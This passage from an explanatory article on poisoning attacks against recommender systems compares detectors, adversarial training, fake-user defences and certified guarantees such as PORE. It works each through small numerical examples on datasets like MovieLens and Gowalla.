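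*IndirectAD* also used FAP and reports the result as an AUC, the probability that a random fake user looks more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. FAP's highest AUC was 0.22, which the paper treats as a failure to detect the attack. The ranking is still informative, because reversing it would give an AUC of 0.78, but an operator would need some confirmed fake users to know to reverse it.

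A simpler detector in the same paper scores each profile by how often its pairs of items occur together across the site. With ten fake users, it reached an AUC of 0.72 on *IndirectAD* and 0.60 on the attack of Tang and colleagues. At an AUC of 0.72, among 22,000 readers, about 6,000 real people look more suspicious than the average fake user.

The paper then weakened the pattern that this detector looks for, giving only 30% of the fake users both the trigger and the target. The detector's AUC fell to 0.61, but the attack's hit ratio also fell by nearly half, from 0.74% to 0.40%. This is one of the few experiments that adapt the attack to a defence, though the defence itself stayed the same.

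*IndirectAD* also suggests watching for pairs of items that suddenly occur together more often than chance predicts. One measure is lift, the number of users who have both items divided by the number expected if the clicks were independent. Suppose a target has five genuine readers and a trigger has 50, with none in common. Ten fake users who click both would give the pair a lift of about 240. But two volumes of an obscure series with the same five genuine readers would have a lift of about 4,400, so detection would have to rely mostly on the timing of the change.

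### Fake users in the model's own space

Tang and colleagues looked for traces of fake users in the vectors a recommender learns. They trained WRMF and Mult-VAE on Gowalla data that included the fake users, then used principal component analysis to plot every user's vector in two dimensions. In WRMF's space, fake users with random fillers formed visible clusters, while the learned ones were spread among the real users. In Mult-VAE's space, the learned fake users also stood out. The places they clicked had almost the same popularity distribution as those real users clicked, so popularity did not help distinguish them.

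The attacker had optimised these profiles on WRMF, with no term for concealment. An operator who runs one model could therefore train a different one just to look for odd groups of users, and Tang and colleagues add that finding one fake user makes its neighbours suspect. The idea is promising, but so far only a plot supports it. They didn't build a detector from it or count how many real users would fall inside the suspicious region, which could include fans of a single niche, since they also cluster.

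### Training a recommender to resist

The alternative is to leave the fake users in the data and make the model less sensitive to them. Adversarial training is the standard method. Adversarial Personalized Ranking (2018) applies it to BPR by minimising

$$L_{\text{BPR}}(\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{BPR}}(\theta+\Delta)$$

The second term is the loss after the worst small shift $\Delta$ of the user and item vectors. To keep both terms low, the model has to give the items a user clicked much higher scores than the others, so that a small shift doesn't change the items' order. An attacker would then have to shift the vectors further to get a target item onto the list.

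The loss in adversarial training covers every click in the data, including the fake ones, so the model also learns to keep the target well above other items for the fake users. This reinforces the association that the attacker planted, and only experiments can show whether that effect outweighs the protection the training gives. *IndirectAD* lists adversarial training as a possible countermeasure but leaves testing it to future work.

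Chenwang Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, argue that shifting a model's parameters poorly imitates an attack that adds users. In their method, the operator also injects fake users, choosing profiles that reduce the model's training error. They report that this protected recommenders from five poisoning attacks better than earlier defences did, and in most cases also improved the recommendations.

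In the one-factor model, the attacker's user clicks T and A, which raises T's factor to 0.081. The operator can return it to zero by adding a user who clicks T and B, but has to know that T is the target. Without that knowledge, the operator could add a user who clicks only A, which lowers T's factor just to 0.079. A real defence can use many more profiles, so this example doesn't establish how well the method works, but it does suggest that identifying the target matters a lot.

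### A guarantee from many small recommenders

A defence that stops today's attacks may fail against a new one designed to evade it. Certified defences prove a limit on what any attack of a given size can do. In 2021 such proofs existed for classifiers, which output one label, and Huang and colleagues suggested extending them to recommenders, which output a list. Jinyuan Jia and colleagues did so in *PORE* (2023). Their system trains many recommenders on random samples of users and recommends the items that most of them choose. If it recommends $N$ items to a user without an attack, it will still recommend at least $r$ of them under attack, whatever the fake users click, where $r$ depends on the user and the number of fake users.

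A simplified version shows where such a guarantee comes from. Let each small recommender learn from the user's own history and $s$ other accounts drawn at random, and let $\rho$ be the share of samples that contain at least one fake account. Recommenders trained on the other samples behave exactly as they would without an attack. Suppose that a share $p_A$ of these recommend item A and a smaller share $p_B$ recommend item B. In the worst case, every recommender that saw a fake account switches to B. Item A still stays ahead as long as

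$$(1-\rho)\,p_A>(1-\rho)\,p_B+\rho,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_A-p_B>\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With 943 real users and samples of 50, one fake user appears in 5.3% of the samples, so item A is safe if it leads item B by 6 percentage points. With nine fake users, 39% of the samples contain at least one. Item A then needs a lead of 63 points, which few items will have.

Smaller samples of users would contain fewer fake accounts but produce less accurate recommenders. In MovieLens 100K, 50 users supply about 5,300 ratings for 1,682 films, or about three per film. An operator who uses smaller samples for protection therefore loses accuracy whether or not an attack ever happens.

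The guarantee also protects against some attacks better than others. If nine of ten recommendations are certain to survive, an attacker can't ruin the list but could still promote a single item into the tenth place. To rule that out, the operator would have to certify the whole list.

A larger site faces the same trade-off. In the simplified version, no lead is large enough once half of the samples contain a fake account. If there is one fake user for every 100 real ones, this happens when each sample contains about 70 accounts, whether the site has a thousand customers or ten million.
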